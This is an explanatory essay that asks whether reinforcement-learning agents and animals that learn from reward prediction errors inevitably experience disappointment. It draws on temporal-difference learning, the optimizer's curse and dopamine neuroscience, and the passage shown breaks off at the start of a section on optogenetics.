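# Is disappointment unavoidable for agents that learn from prediction errors?

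## What is a prediction error, and why might it make disappointment unavoidable?

Many animals, people and computer programs learn by comparing what they get with what they expected. Psychologists have studied such learning since the late nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike shut cats in a box with a lever that let them out to a piece of fish, and found that they pressed it more and more often over repeated trials. Computer scientists have since built the field of reinforcement learning on the same idea.

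The central quantity in the modern theory is the prediction error, which is what the learner obtained minus what it expected. If the outcome is better than expected, the error is positive and the learner expects more next time; if it is worse, the error is negative and the learner expects less. Neuroscientists have found a signal much like this in mammalian brain cells that release dopamine.

People feel disappointed when an outcome falls short of what they expected. If an agent learns from its prediction errors, and some of those errors must be negative, then perhaps it cannot avoid occasional disappointment, even if nothing bad ever happens to it. This is rather hard to check, partly because it is easy to confuse an outcome that is worse than expected with one that is bad.

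### Reward, value and the error

An agent is anything that acts and learns from what happens next. Reward is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for the agent at a given moment. A positive reward is good in absolute terms (food, warmth, money), a negative one is bad (an electric shock), and zero is neither.

Value is the reward that an agent expects from a situation or an action, including reward that comes later. A situation can therefore have a high value without being immediately rewarding. In *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter by Aapo Hyvärinen of the University of Helsinki, a robot learns to fetch orange juice from a fridge. Standing next to the fridge brings no reward, but that location acquires a high value because juice tends to follow.

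Now suppose that an agent expects a reward of 10 and receives 6. The prediction error is 6 − 10 = −4. The agent does not throw its old expectation away on the strength of one result. It moves part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how far. With a learning rate of 0.1 the agent shifts its expectation by a tenth of the error:

new expectation = 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 9.6

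If 6 comes again, the error is −3.6 and the expectation drops to 9.24. Ten sixes in a row produce ten negative errors, the last about −1.5, and the agent still expects roughly 7.4 afterwards. With a learning rate of 1, only the first error would have been negative, because the agent would have expected 6 from the second trial on. But such an agent would also reset its expectation to match every fluke.

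All ten outcomes in that run were good, but all ten errors were negative. The same outcome of 6 would have produced an error of +4 in an agent that expected only 2. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, treats this dependence on the prediction as a key feature of the signal. Bad outcomes can also produce positive errors. Someone who expects a dental appointment to be a −10 and finds it a −6 has an error of +4.

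A prediction error alone doesn't show whether an outcome was good. Daswani and Leike (2015) illustrate this in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* by adding a constant to every reward. Suppose an agent expects 10 and receives 6, an error of −4. If every reward is raised by 100, then once the agent has adjusted it expects 110 and receives 106, and the error is still −4. If every reward is instead lowered by 20, it expects −10 and receives −14, which is again an error of −4. The best action also remains best by the same margin in each case. An agent that receives only large rewards can therefore make exactly the same corrections as one that receives only punishments.

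### Errors before any reward arrives

So far the agent has had to wait for its reward to find out that it was wrong. Usually it finds out earlier. The temporal-difference error covers this, because it takes in the change in expected future reward at each step as well as the reward received:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's previous situation and s′ is its current one. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates, which may be wrong, of the reward to come from each situation, and r is the reward it received in moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If γ is 0.9, for example, reward one step later counts nine tenths as much. The result, δ (delta), is the prediction error. If nothing can follow s′, V(s′) is zero and δ is the reward the agent received minus the reward it expected, as in the example with 10 and 6.

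Hyvärinen describes a cleaning robot that heads for a very dusty room, where it expects a large reward, and finds the door locked. Suppose the robot valued the trip at 10, has received nothing yet, and can now do no better than a smaller room worth 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5, even though the robot has lost no reward it had already received. If it had just picked up 2 units of dust in the corridor, the error would still be −3.5, despite that reward.

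Daswani and Leike split the error into these two parts, called payout (the reward received minus the reward expected at that moment) and good news (the change in what the agent expects from the future). In their example, Mary is flying on a budget airline and unexpectedly gets a free drink. As she starts drinking it, the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the good news term is so negative that the sum is far below zero. Most people would agree that this is a bad moment for Mary. But her future really is bad, so the example doesn't help with the harder case, in which the agent merely learns that a very good future will be a fairly good one.

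### Four things that are easy to confuse

"Disappointing" can refer to a bad event, a shortfall, an urge to get away or an unpleasant feeling. These need separate names because an agent that expects a reward of 10 and receives 6 has clearly had a shortfall but not a bad event, and it remains open whether it has the urge or the feeling.

| | What it is | Expects 10, receives 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reward | The agent receives something bad in absolute terms | Absent: 6 is good |
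| Negative prediction error | The agent receives less than it expected | Present: −4 |
| Aversive state | The agent works to escape or avoid the state it is in | Arithmetic cannot settle it; behaviour might |
| State that feels bad | The agent has an experience on the unpleasant side of neutral | Neither arithmetic nor behaviour settles it alone |

Here, disappointment means an aversive state caused by an outcome that is worse than expected. It is distinct from a negative prediction error, which is only the difference between two numbers. A spreadsheet can compute an error of −4 and lower an estimate from 10 to 9.6, presumably without being in any aversive state.

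Whether an aversive state is also felt is a separate question, which researchers on animal emotion are careful to leave open. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a review, uses "affective" and "valenced" for states that resemble human ones but that the animal may or may not experience, and reserves "feelings" for conscious states. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* similarly holds that approach, avoidance and later choices help to show what an animal values but do not by themselves show that it feels anything.

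Some scientists use "valence" for any state that pushes an animal towards or away from things, and others use it for a subjective feeling of good or bad. *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* asks researchers to at least state which they mean. Here it means how good or bad a state feels, from very unpleasant, through a neutral point that feels neither good nor bad, to very pleasant.

*Does Neutral Affect Exist?* (Gasper, Spencer and Hu, 2019) collects evidence that there is such a level, which some psychologists have doubted because people are always feeling something. People report a fair amount of neutral feeling when experimenters ask them directly how much they feel "so-so", "meh" or nothing in particular. In the control groups of three experiments on social rejection, neutral feeling averaged between 3.0 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which was higher than positive feeling in one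 experiment and not significantly different from it in the other two. People who looked at neutral photographs also reported less neutral feeling if they were doing a demanding mental task at the same time. This would be expected if feeling neutral takes up some attention, but not if it is merely an absence of feeling.

In the same work, Gasper and colleagues find that neutral feeling can occur together with pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which complicates the picture of a single line with zero in the middle. They want researchers to measure neutral feeling separately instead of inferring it from the absence of the others. A neutral point is still useful for asking whether a moment was unpleasant on the whole, but it is probably a blurry region.

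They also distinguish how a person evaluates a situation from how pleasant the resulting state is. Someone who expected 10 and got 6 can correctly judge the result a let-down and still feel fine.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for unavoidable disappointment has three premises:

1. Any learner will sometimes do worse than it expected.
2. Such shortfalls put it in a state that it works to escape or avoid.
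3. That state feels bad, below the neutral point, even when the outcome was good.

So a learning agent must sometimes suffer disappointment.

Hyvärinen (2022) makes a similar argument in *Painful intelligence*, the book that contains the robot chapter. He assumes that frustration is the main cause of suffering, and argues that frustration is inevitable. By frustration he means an agent's failure to reach a goal or get a reward that it wanted or expected. For agents that learn from reward, he measures it as the "reward loss", which is the expected reward minus the obtained reward, or zero if that is negative. The agent that expected 10 and received 6 has a reward loss of 4. He concludes that learning algorithms need repeated frustration to work, and that intelligence may be impossible without some frustration.

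Hyvärinen assumes the link between the shortfall and suffering at the outset. Daswani and Leike propose a similar link by defining an agent's happiness as its temporal-difference error, and they call the agent unhappy whenever the error is negative. But they set consciousness aside, so being unhappy in their sense doesn't imply feeling bad.

Hyvärinen has a reason for looking to expectations. If an agent suffers when it gets little reward, some baseline has to separate low reward from high, and every agent that learns from prediction errors already has one in its own expectation. The trick of adding a constant to all rewards supports the same idea, since the learning problem itself has no natural zero. I find this a decent reason to suspect that feeling depends on expectation somehow, but it falls well short of showing that the neutral point is exactly what the agent expected. An animal's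 body might set that point by other means, such as hunger, warmth or the absence of injury, and then a good meal that was smaller than usual would still be pleasant.

The three premises need different kinds of evidence. The premise that every learner sometimes does worse than it expected is mathematical. Daswani and Leike prove that the errors of an agent that knows its world average out to zero, but their proof doesn't settle whether some other agent could avoid negative errors entirely.

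Suppose an animal that used to get 10 units of food now gets 6. Its behaviour shows that the shortfall is aversive if it leaves the 6 for nothing at all, or works to get away from the place where it gets the 6, while an animal that has only ever had 6 does neither. Moving to a place that offers 8 isn't enough, because that makes sense whether or not the shortfall is aversive. Schultz reports that rodents do more of whatever reduces an artificial inhibition of their dopamine cells. This is some evidence that shortfalls are aversive, though silencing cells with light is not the same as giving an animal less food.

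The premise that the state feels bad is the hardest to test. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* recounts that people's happiness ratings in gambling tasks fall after negative prediction errors. But someone whose rating falls from 70 to 60 out of 100 may still feel fairly good throughout. Gasper and colleagues quote an older warning that knowing a person is not happy doesn't justify inferring that the person feels bad. To support the premise, ratings would have to drop below a marked neutral point after a good outcome. Animals and artificial agents give no ratings that could settle the question, so any conclusion about them also depends on a view about which systems are conscious.

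### Feeling bad and feeling less good

The argument can end in a strong conclusion, that some moments feel bad, or in a weaker one, that some moments feel less good than others. Three made-up rules for how the agent with 10 expected and 6 received might feel, with zero as neutral, show how little separates them:

- If feeling equals reward plus error, the agent feels 6 − 4 = +2. That is pleasant, and much less pleasant than the +10 it would have felt had the full reward come as expected.
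- If the error counts double, the agent feels 6 − 8 = −2, which is unpleasant.
- If feeling equals the error alone, as in Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, the agent feels −4. On this rule a 10 that arrives exactly as expected feels like nothing.

Under all three rules, a shortfall feels worse than getting what was expected, so an experiment that finds only a drop in feeling would not show which rule is right. The strong conclusion holds only if the error sometimes outweighs the goodness of the outcome. The weaker conclusion would hold even for a learner whose worst moment was mildly pleasant, and people would not ordinarily say that such a learner suffers.

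## Can a learner avoid ever doing worse than it expected?

A learner can avoid ever doing worse than it expected, but only by expecting no more than the worst that could happen. Learners like that tend to choose badly. The premise that every possible learner will sometimes do worse than it expected is therefore false, but it is close to true for learners with accurate expectations, as long as their world varies or can get worse.

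Suppose an agent starts a task expecting a total reward of 10 and receives 6. Without discounting, and if its estimates stay the same during the task, its temporal-difference errors must add up to −4. There might be a single error of −4, or one of −5 and one of +1. Each error is the reward received, plus the estimate for the new situation, minus the estimate for the old one. When the errors are added up, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. This leaves the total reward minus the first estimate, which is 6 − 10 = −4. Discounting changes how much the later rewards and errors count, but the estimates still cancel.

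An agent that has no negative prediction errors during a task therefore receives at least the total it expected at the start. For this to hold in every possible outcome, the agent can't start out expecting more than the lowest total the task could give.

### Making every outcome better

One might hope to rule out negative errors by making everything that happens to the agent good. This doesn't work, because expectations rise too, and the errors end up as they were. That holds even when the agent looks further ahead. Suppose every reward rises by a constant c in a task that never ends. The agent gets c extra now, another c on the next step that counts for γc, and so on. Once it has adjusted, every value has risen by

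c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every situation by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If c is 10 and γ is 0.9, the increase is 100. Once the agent's predictions have risen by that amount, the temporal-difference error gains 10 from the reward and 0.9 × 100 = 90 from the situation the agent has reached, and loses 100 because the agent expected more from the situation it left. These changes cancel, so the error is the same as before.

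The agent does benefit while it is adjusting. Just after the rise, it still expects the old rewards, so every error is 10 higher than it would have been. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), raising every reward by a constant has the same effect on learning as keeping the rewards the same and starting with lower estimates. The benefit is therefore temporary and comes from the agent expecting too little.

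Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add a complication for tasks that end. The end state's value stays at zero however large the rewards are, because nothing follows it, and adding a constant to every reward can change which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. Suppose one option gives a reward of 5 and ends the task, while another gives 1 on each of three steps before the task ends. The first is better, with a total of 5 against 3. If every reward rises by 10, the second is better, with 33 against 15.

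Higher rewards can even make negative errors larger if the agent doesn't know when a game will end. Suppose a game is equally likely to stop now or continue for one more round, which gives a reward of 2. The agent expects 1, so its error is −1 if the game stops. If the reward is 12 instead, the agent expects 6, and its error is −6 if the game stops.

### An agent that knows its world

An agent knows its world if its estimate for each situation is the true average of the discounted reward to come. Daswani and Leike prove (their Proposition 5) that such an agent has an expected error of zero, at every moment and under any policy. The true average equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The error is the actual value of that sum minus the estimate, so on average it is zero.

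If a set of prediction errors averages zero, then either all of them are zero or some are negative. An agent that knows the odds perfectly, but not the outcomes in advance, therefore avoids negative errors only if nothing that matters to it varies by chance. For example, suppose a reward is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The agent correctly expects 10, so its error is −2 half the time and +2 the other half.

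Advance warning only moves the error earlier. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10, and a light then shows red before a reward of 8 or green before a reward of 12. Ignoring discounting over the short wait, the agent has an error of −2 when the light turns red and none when the 8 arrives. The warning would prevent the error only if it came before the agent expected anything.

Prediction errors can average zero without being negative half of the time. Suppose a reward is 10 on 99 occasions out of 100 and 1,010 on the other. An agent that knows these odds expects 20, so its error is −10 whenever the reward is 10. If the rare reward is 0 instead of 1,010, the agent expects 9.9, so it does slightly better than expected when the reward is 10 and has an error of −9.9 when it is 0. Both agents sometimes do worse than they expected, as the premise states, but the first does so on 99 per cent of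 occasions and the second on 1 per cent.

### Knowing the best policy without following it

Designers often make a learning agent act at random now and then so that it can find better options than those it knows. Suppose an agent can choose between an action with a reward of 10 and one with a reward of 6, and it takes the worse one 5 per cent of the time. It has learned that the best policy yields 10 here, so it values the situation at 10. Its error is 0 when it takes the better action and −4 when it takes the worse one, which averages −0.2. Daswani and Leike prove in their Proposition 6 that the average error of an agent like this is never above zero.

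Q-learning, a very common algorithm, learns the value of the best policy in this way while following another. SARSA, a close relative, learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its mistakes. It would value the situation at 9.8, and its errors of +0.2 and −3.8 would average zero over time. Daswani and Leike, who define happiness as the temporal-difference error, conclude that SARSA agents are happier on average than Q-learning agents.

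This result depends on when one takes the agent's expectation. Daswani and Leike compare the outcome with what the agent expected before it chose. But Q-learning corrects its estimate for the particular action, and an agent that has already picked the worse action expects 6 and gets 6, so the error it learns from is zero. The drop of 4 comes earlier, when the agent picks that action. We can't tell from the mathematics which of these expectations would matter to the agent, if either does.

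### A predictable world and a start from zero

Now take an agent that knows nothing and starts with every estimate at zero. Suppose that:

- its world is deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result
- no reward is negative
- it follows a fixed policy, and keeps a separate estimate for each situation

This agent never has a negative error, at any stage of its learning.

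To see why, call r + γV(s′) the target for V(s). The error is the target minus the estimate, so we only need to show that no estimate is ever higher than its target. This is true at the start, when every estimate is 0 and every target is just the reward, which is at least 0.

If no estimate is above its target before an update, none is afterwards. The update moves one situation's estimate part of the way up to its target, or all the way if the learning rate is 1, so that estimate can't overshoot. The targets for situations that lead to this one can then only rise or stay the same, while the estimates for those other situations haven't moved. If the situation leads back to itself, its own target also can only rise or stay the same.

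Suppose a corridor with no reward leads to a room that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and both value estimates start at 0. On the first four visits, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 in the room and 0, 4.5, 4.5 and about 3.4 in the corridor. The room's estimate rises towards 10 and the corridor's towards 9, and neither ever passes its limit.

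The estimates don't have to start at zero. If rewards could be as low as −10 on every step, an agent with γ = 0.9 could start every estimate at −100 and the same proof would still work. So the agent avoids disappointment by starting with low expectations, and an agent whose life is mostly bad can do this just as well as one whose life is good.

Keeping the estimates separate also matters. Most current agents use a neural network, in which raising one estimate usually changes others. If a network treats a situation worth 10 and another worth 6 as the same, their shared estimate rises above 6, and the next time the agent gets 6, it does worse than it expected. This can happen even in a perfectly predictable world, because the outcomes look random to an agent that can't tell the two situations apart.

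### Expecting only the worst

When rewards are random, starting with an expectation of zero only delays the negative errors. An agent that gets 8 or 12 at even odds will soon expect more than 8, and the next 8 will then produce a negative error.

An agent that permanently expected 8 would never do worse than it expected, since its errors would be 0 and +4. But if it chose by its expectations, it would prefer a sure 9 to this gamble, which is worth 10 on average, and so give up an average of 1 unit of reward each time. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which concerns training agents to avoid risk, reports the same general problem, that agents that optimise for the worst case can end up with overly pessimistic policies.

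The agent also has to learn what the worst case is. Suppose it expects the lowest reward it has seen so far. If its first reward is 12, it expects 12, and a second reward of 8 is 4 less than expected. Each new low causes another shortfall. New lows become rarer, and if rewards can take any value in a range, a hundred independent draws would include about four on average, not counting the first draw. To avoid shortfalls altogether, the agent would have to know a lower limit on rewards before it had any experience.

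An agent that chose by the average but judged results by the worst case would still expect 10 on average from the gamble, since that is why it chose it. It would never get less than the worst case of 8, but an 8 would still be below the average it expected, and it would have to lower its estimate of that average. This approach therefore avoids shortfalls only if the worst case, rather than the average, counts as the agent's expectation.

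### What low expectations cost

Daswani and Leike's Example 8 shows how an agent can go wrong by expecting too little, even where nothing is random. In the first of two situations, the agent can stay and get 0 on every step, or leave for the second situation and get −1 once. In the second situation, it can stay and get 2 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the endless 2s are worth 4, so leaving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Staying in the first situation is worth 0, so the agent should leave.

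If the agent's starting estimate for leaving is slightly below zero, it never leaves, and all its errors and rewards are exactly zero. If the estimate is slightly above zero, the agent leaves and has an error slightly below −1, which it has to go through once to find the better place. Its next error is about +2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error then shrinks by 5 per cent per step and is still about +0.2 after some 45 steps.

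Leaving has a reward of −1 in this example, but the same errors occur when every reward is positive. By the constant-shift argument, we can add 2 to every reward and 4 to every starting estimate without changing the errors. Staying then gives a reward of 2, leaving gives 1, and the second situation gives 4 on every step. The cautious agent still stays and gets 2 per step, when it could have left and got 4 per step from then on.

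The same thing can happen to the agent that starts from zero. The proof above also covers a Q-learning agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, because the maximum of several estimates that never fall can't fall either. If such an agent happens to stay on its first step in the shifted world, its estimate for staying rises above zero while its estimate for leaving remains at zero, so it stays forever. It never has a negative error, but it gets half the reward it could. The extreme case, which Daswani and Leike also discuss, is an agent whose estimates are all permanently below the worst possible outcome. Its errors are positive on every step, but it doesn't learn which actions are good.

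Müller and Kudenko ran into a similar problem with an agent that had to cross a 25 by 25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They guided the agent with extra rewards, which were zero for every best move and negative for any other. An agent that started with all its estimates at 0 learned the task quickly, but one that started at −1 hadn't settled on a solution after 100,000 training steps. When estimates start too low, the agent can fix on whichever poor moves it happened to try early. Starting at +1 also failed, because every untried move then looks better than the ones the agent knows, and it has to try them all. Both low and very high initial expectations can therefore hinder learning.

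Designers sometimes deliberately make an agent expect too much. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a method that lowers every reward slightly, so that an agent whose estimates start at zero is too optimistic. Negative errors then lower its estimates for the options it tries, which leads it to try others. Without those errors, the agent would need some other reason to explore.

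### When the world gets worse

An agent that knows rewards will fall from 10 to 6 on a certain date can lower its estimates on schedule and avoid any error. But if it couldn't have predicted when the fall would come and rightly expected 10, getting 6 gives it an error of −4 under any learning rule. Even when rewards only ever rise, an agent can have negative errors if a reward is a sign that later ones will be lower than it expected.

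An agent that knows its reward might drop can still do much worse than it expected. Suppose that an agent gets 10 on each step, and that after each step there is a 1 in 100 chance that the reward drops to 6 for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless 6s are worth 60 and endless 10s would be worth 100. Before the drop, the accurate estimate is about 96.7. Each step without the drop then produces an error of about +0.33, meaning the agent does slightly better than it expected, and the step with the drop produces an error of about −32.7. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors average zero, as they must when the estimate is accurate.

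To avoid ever doing worse than it expected, the agent would have to value its good situation as though the drop were about to happen, at 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. It would then give up that situation for a guaranteed reward of 7 on every step, which is worth 70, even though an accurate estimate of the situation's value is 96.7.

### Choosing what looks best

So far the agents' estimates have been accurate or too low. But an agent whose estimates are each right on average can still, on average, get less than it expected.

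Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain why an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to be disappointed. Suppose an agent has three options, all truly worth 10, and its estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates are 9.6, 10.3 and 11.2, the agent picks the third option, expects 11.2 and gets 10, which is an error of −1.2. The highest of three such estimates is about 10.85 on average, so if the agent always picks the highest, its average shortfall is 0.85. It gets less than it expected unless all three estimates are below 10, which happens one time in eight.

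The average shortfall is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It grows because more options mean more chances for one of them to look much better than it is. Smith and Winkler call this average the "expected disappointment", though it is only a shortfall.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) proves that this holds for any unbiased estimates, whatever their distribution. The option the agent picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. So the agent overestimates its pick by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of the truly best option averages zero, so the overestimate of the pick averages at least zero.

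Equal options are the worst case. If one option is clearly better than the others, the agent will usually pick it for the right reason. In the original paper the shortfall seemed to vanish quite quickly as the options moved apart, but a reader noticed an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. These are some of the corrected figures, for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

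| Gap between neighbouring options | Average shortfall | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The paper gave a shortfall of 0.22 for a gap of 1. The shortfall also shrinks if the estimates tend to err in the same direction. If all three are too high by the same amount, for instance, picking the highest adds no further bias.

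The agent can be disappointed in this way without choosing badly. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is in the forecast, which is too optimistic because the agent has selected whatever looked good. In the example with three equal options, every choice is equally good.

If every option always gives a reward of exactly 10, experience ends the disappointment. Suppose the agent with estimates of 9.6, 10.3 and 11.2 fully corrects an estimate as soon as it tries the option. It tries the third option, then the second, and learns that each gives 10. From then on it expects 10 and gets 10. It has been disappointed once for each option it overrated. It never tries the first option, so it never learns that its estimate of 9.6 was too low.

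Overestimates take longer to correct in larger problems, because one can cause another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) studied DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. DQN uses a form of Q-learning, so the target for each estimate includes the highest estimate for the next situation. If that estimate is too high, the target is too high as well, and the update passes the error back to the previous situation. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the actions in a situation are equally good and the estimates are not all correct, the highest estimate is too high even when the overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly. In the six games they illustrate, DQN's estimates ended up well above the reward it collected, sometimes vastly so. By the sum at the start of this section, an agent that collects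 less than it estimated must have had negative prediction errors on balance as it played.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to evaluate it, since an action overestimated in one set may not be overestimated in the other. This made the estimates more accurate and improved scores on several games. But the second set is an older copy of the first, so the two tend to share their mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, find that overestimation persists for this reason. They trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, show that double Q-learning can instead underestimate values, and that an agent may then settle on a solution that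 isn't the best one, much like the agent in Example 8 that never leaves.

### Correcting for the choice

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to be sceptical of the estimates. The agent starts with a prior, which is its view of what options of this kind tend to be worth before it has looked at any particular one. It then moves each estimate towards the prior average:

corrected estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

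The weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation error. Suppose that options are worth 10 on average, and that their true values and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Then w is ½, and an estimate of 12 becomes 11. If all options are known to be worth exactly 10, as in the earlier example, w is 0 and the agent ignores its estimates.

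An agent with three options and w = ½ that takes its estimates at face value would expect 11.2 from its choice, on average, but get 10.6. With the correction, it expects 10.6. Its choice stays the same, because moving every estimate halfway to 10 doesn't change their order. The correction can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 12 with an error of standard deviation 2 becomes 10.4, while an estimate of 11 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 becomes 10.8, so the agent should take the option with the lower original estimate.

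The correction works because a corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that would have produced that estimate. The agent chooses using only the estimates, which the correction has already taken into account. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* for online experiments, in which a company tests many product changes and launches the ones that look best. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the uncorrected estimates for the selected changes were too high, and the corrected ones were right on average.

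They also show that the correction needed depends on how the options came about. If a company tests many different changes and keeps the winners, the original correction is enough. If it tests a single change many times and looks only at the tests that went well, it needs a further adjustment, because it is ignoring evidence about that change.

Ben-Haim points out that the prior has to come from somewhere, and a bad one can do harm. When Mudd and colleagues simulated changes that were better than the prior assumed, the simple correction pulled the estimates down too far. When a few changes were far better than the rest, it did worse than no correction. A version that adjusts extreme results only slightly did better. They then checked the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new users or advertisers. Measured against the repeats, the average error was 0.00128 without correction,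 0.00112 with the simple version and 0.00101 with the modified one, so most of the error remained.

Even with a perfect prior, an agent's expectations are right only on average. In the example with w = ½, the true value of the chosen option still varies around the corrected estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The agent gets less than it expected in half of its decisions, and the average shortfall in those cases is about 0.56. It could make shortfalls rarer by lowering its expectations further. But if the true values follow a bell curve, they have no lower limit, so no finite expectation can rule out a shortfall.

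## What happens in the brain when an expected reward does not come?

When an expected reward does not come, cells in the midbrain that release dopamine stop firing for a fraction of a second. This dip is the closest thing in the brain to a negative prediction error. Mice avoid places where experimenters silence these cells, which suggests that dips are aversive. But the forced silences last far longer than natural dips, and a mouse could learn to avoid a place without feeling bad in it.

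### Bursts and pauses

Schultz and his colleagues discovered the pattern by recording from dopamine cells in monkeys. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, describe its three stages:

1. When a monkey gets a reward it did not expect, the cells fire a burst.
2. Once a cue reliably comes before the reward, the cells fire a burst at the cue and respond less to the reward.
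3. If the cue comes but the reward does not, the cells pause at the time when the reward usually arrives.

In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. Suppose the reward is worth 10, with no discounting. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the error is +10 when the reward arrives. After training, the cue raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 10, and because the monkey can't predict when the cue will appear, the error there is +10. The reward then produces no error because the monkey expected it. If the reward doesn't come, the monkey gets 0 instead of 10, and the error is −10.

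*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (Schultz, 2019), a review, describes monkeys that received juice on 75 per cent of trials. If juice counts as 1, the prediction error is +0.25 when it comes and −0.75 when it doesn't, and the activity of dopamine cells rose and dipped accordingly. The experimenters also showed the monkeys a picture with no reward attached, on the same 75 per cent schedule. The cells responded more strongly when the picture was a surprise, but they did not seem to dip when it did not appear. So the dip depends on a missing reward, not on surprise alone.

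Dopamine activity can also dip after a good reward. Schultz recounts an experiment in which mice learned to expect one of two amounts of reward. On rare trials they got an amount in between. If it was only slightly less than the larger amount, dopamine activity dipped, although the mice had received more than the average of the two. He compares this to a restaurant with a brilliant chef and a poor one. If the meal is almost spectacular, the diner realises that the brilliant chef cooked it and made a mistake.

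### The lateral habenula

A small structure called the lateral habenula helps produce the pause in dopamine firing. Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka showed this in monkeys in 2007. Many habenula cells fired more when a cue meant that no reward would come, the opposite of what dopamine cells did. On those trials the habenula cells became active before the dopamine cells went quiet, and weak electrical stimulation of the habenula made the dopamine cells stop firing.

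*The Neural Correlates of Cued Reward Omission* (Mollick, Chang and colleagues, 2021) notes that habenula cells respond to unpleasant events as well as to missing rewards. This overlap is one reason to suspect that missing a reward is unpleasant. *Input specific control of reward and aversion in the ventral tegmental area* (2012) reports that activating the habenula's input to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine cells, was aversive to mice.

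Not all inputs to the habenula have this effect, though. *A hypothalamus-habenula circuit controls aversion* (2019) reports that mice did not avoid a compartment where light activated the habenula's input from the globus pallidus, a region deeper in the brain. The researchers had expected them to avoid it because earlier work had linked that region to aversive signals.

Inhibitory cells next to the dopamine cells also play a part. Tan, Yvon and colleagues (2012), in *GABA Neurons of the VTA Drive Conditioned Place Aversion*, gave anaesthetised mice a brief shock to the foot. The inhibitory cells became active after about 18 milliseconds on average, and the dopamine cells began to go quiet after about 38 milliseconds. When the researchers blocked the receptors through which the inhibitory cells act, 90 per cent of the recorded dopamine cells no longer responded to the shock.

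Donaire and colleagues reported in 2019 that rats with lesions of the lateral habenula were slower to stop responding after the rewards stopped. This delay in extinction has at least two possible explanations. Without the habenula, dopamine cells may pause their firing less, so the rat is slower to correct its expectation. Or the missing reward may be less unpleasant, so the rat has less reason to give up. Since either would delay extinction, the result doesn't show that the pause in firing is aversive.

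### Omitted rewards in people

Mollick and colleagues scanned 19 people who liked orange juice, looking for activity in the habenula. The participants learned that one picture led to juice 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then sometimes showed this picture with a second one, and on those trials the participants always received a neutral solution instead of juice. The habenula was more active for the second picture, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was statistically significant only before they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. They ask for a replication.

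Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, are more confident, writing that the human habenula activates when expected juice does not come. They also review meta-analyses of brain scans in which, when an expected reward does not come, activity rises in parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex and falls in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the midbrain's dopamine.

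Parts of the insula and anterior cingulate are also more active when other players exclude someone from a computer ball game, and this activity correlates with how much distress the person reports. But the anterior cingulate also helps people notice conflicts and adjust what they are doing, so we can't tell from a scan alone whether activity there reflects distress or correction.

Brain waves give some evidence that a stronger error signal can occur without a worse feeling. In one task, participants sometimes lose money after a correct answer because the experimenters have rigged the feedback. Theta waves, which are slow waves over the middle of the forehead, tend to get stronger when an outcome is worse than expected. Green and colleagues report that stronger theta after a loss went with faster responses on the next trial, while weaker theta went with more frustration. If theta directly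 measured how bad the error felt, stronger theta should have gone with more frustration. However, the task involved losing money, which is a negative reward and not just a missing one.

### Silencing dopamine cells with light

To test whether the pause itself is aversive, researchers have to cause one without withholding a reward. They can do this with optogenetics, in which they add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to one type of cell, implant an optical fibre, and use light to switch those cells on or off.

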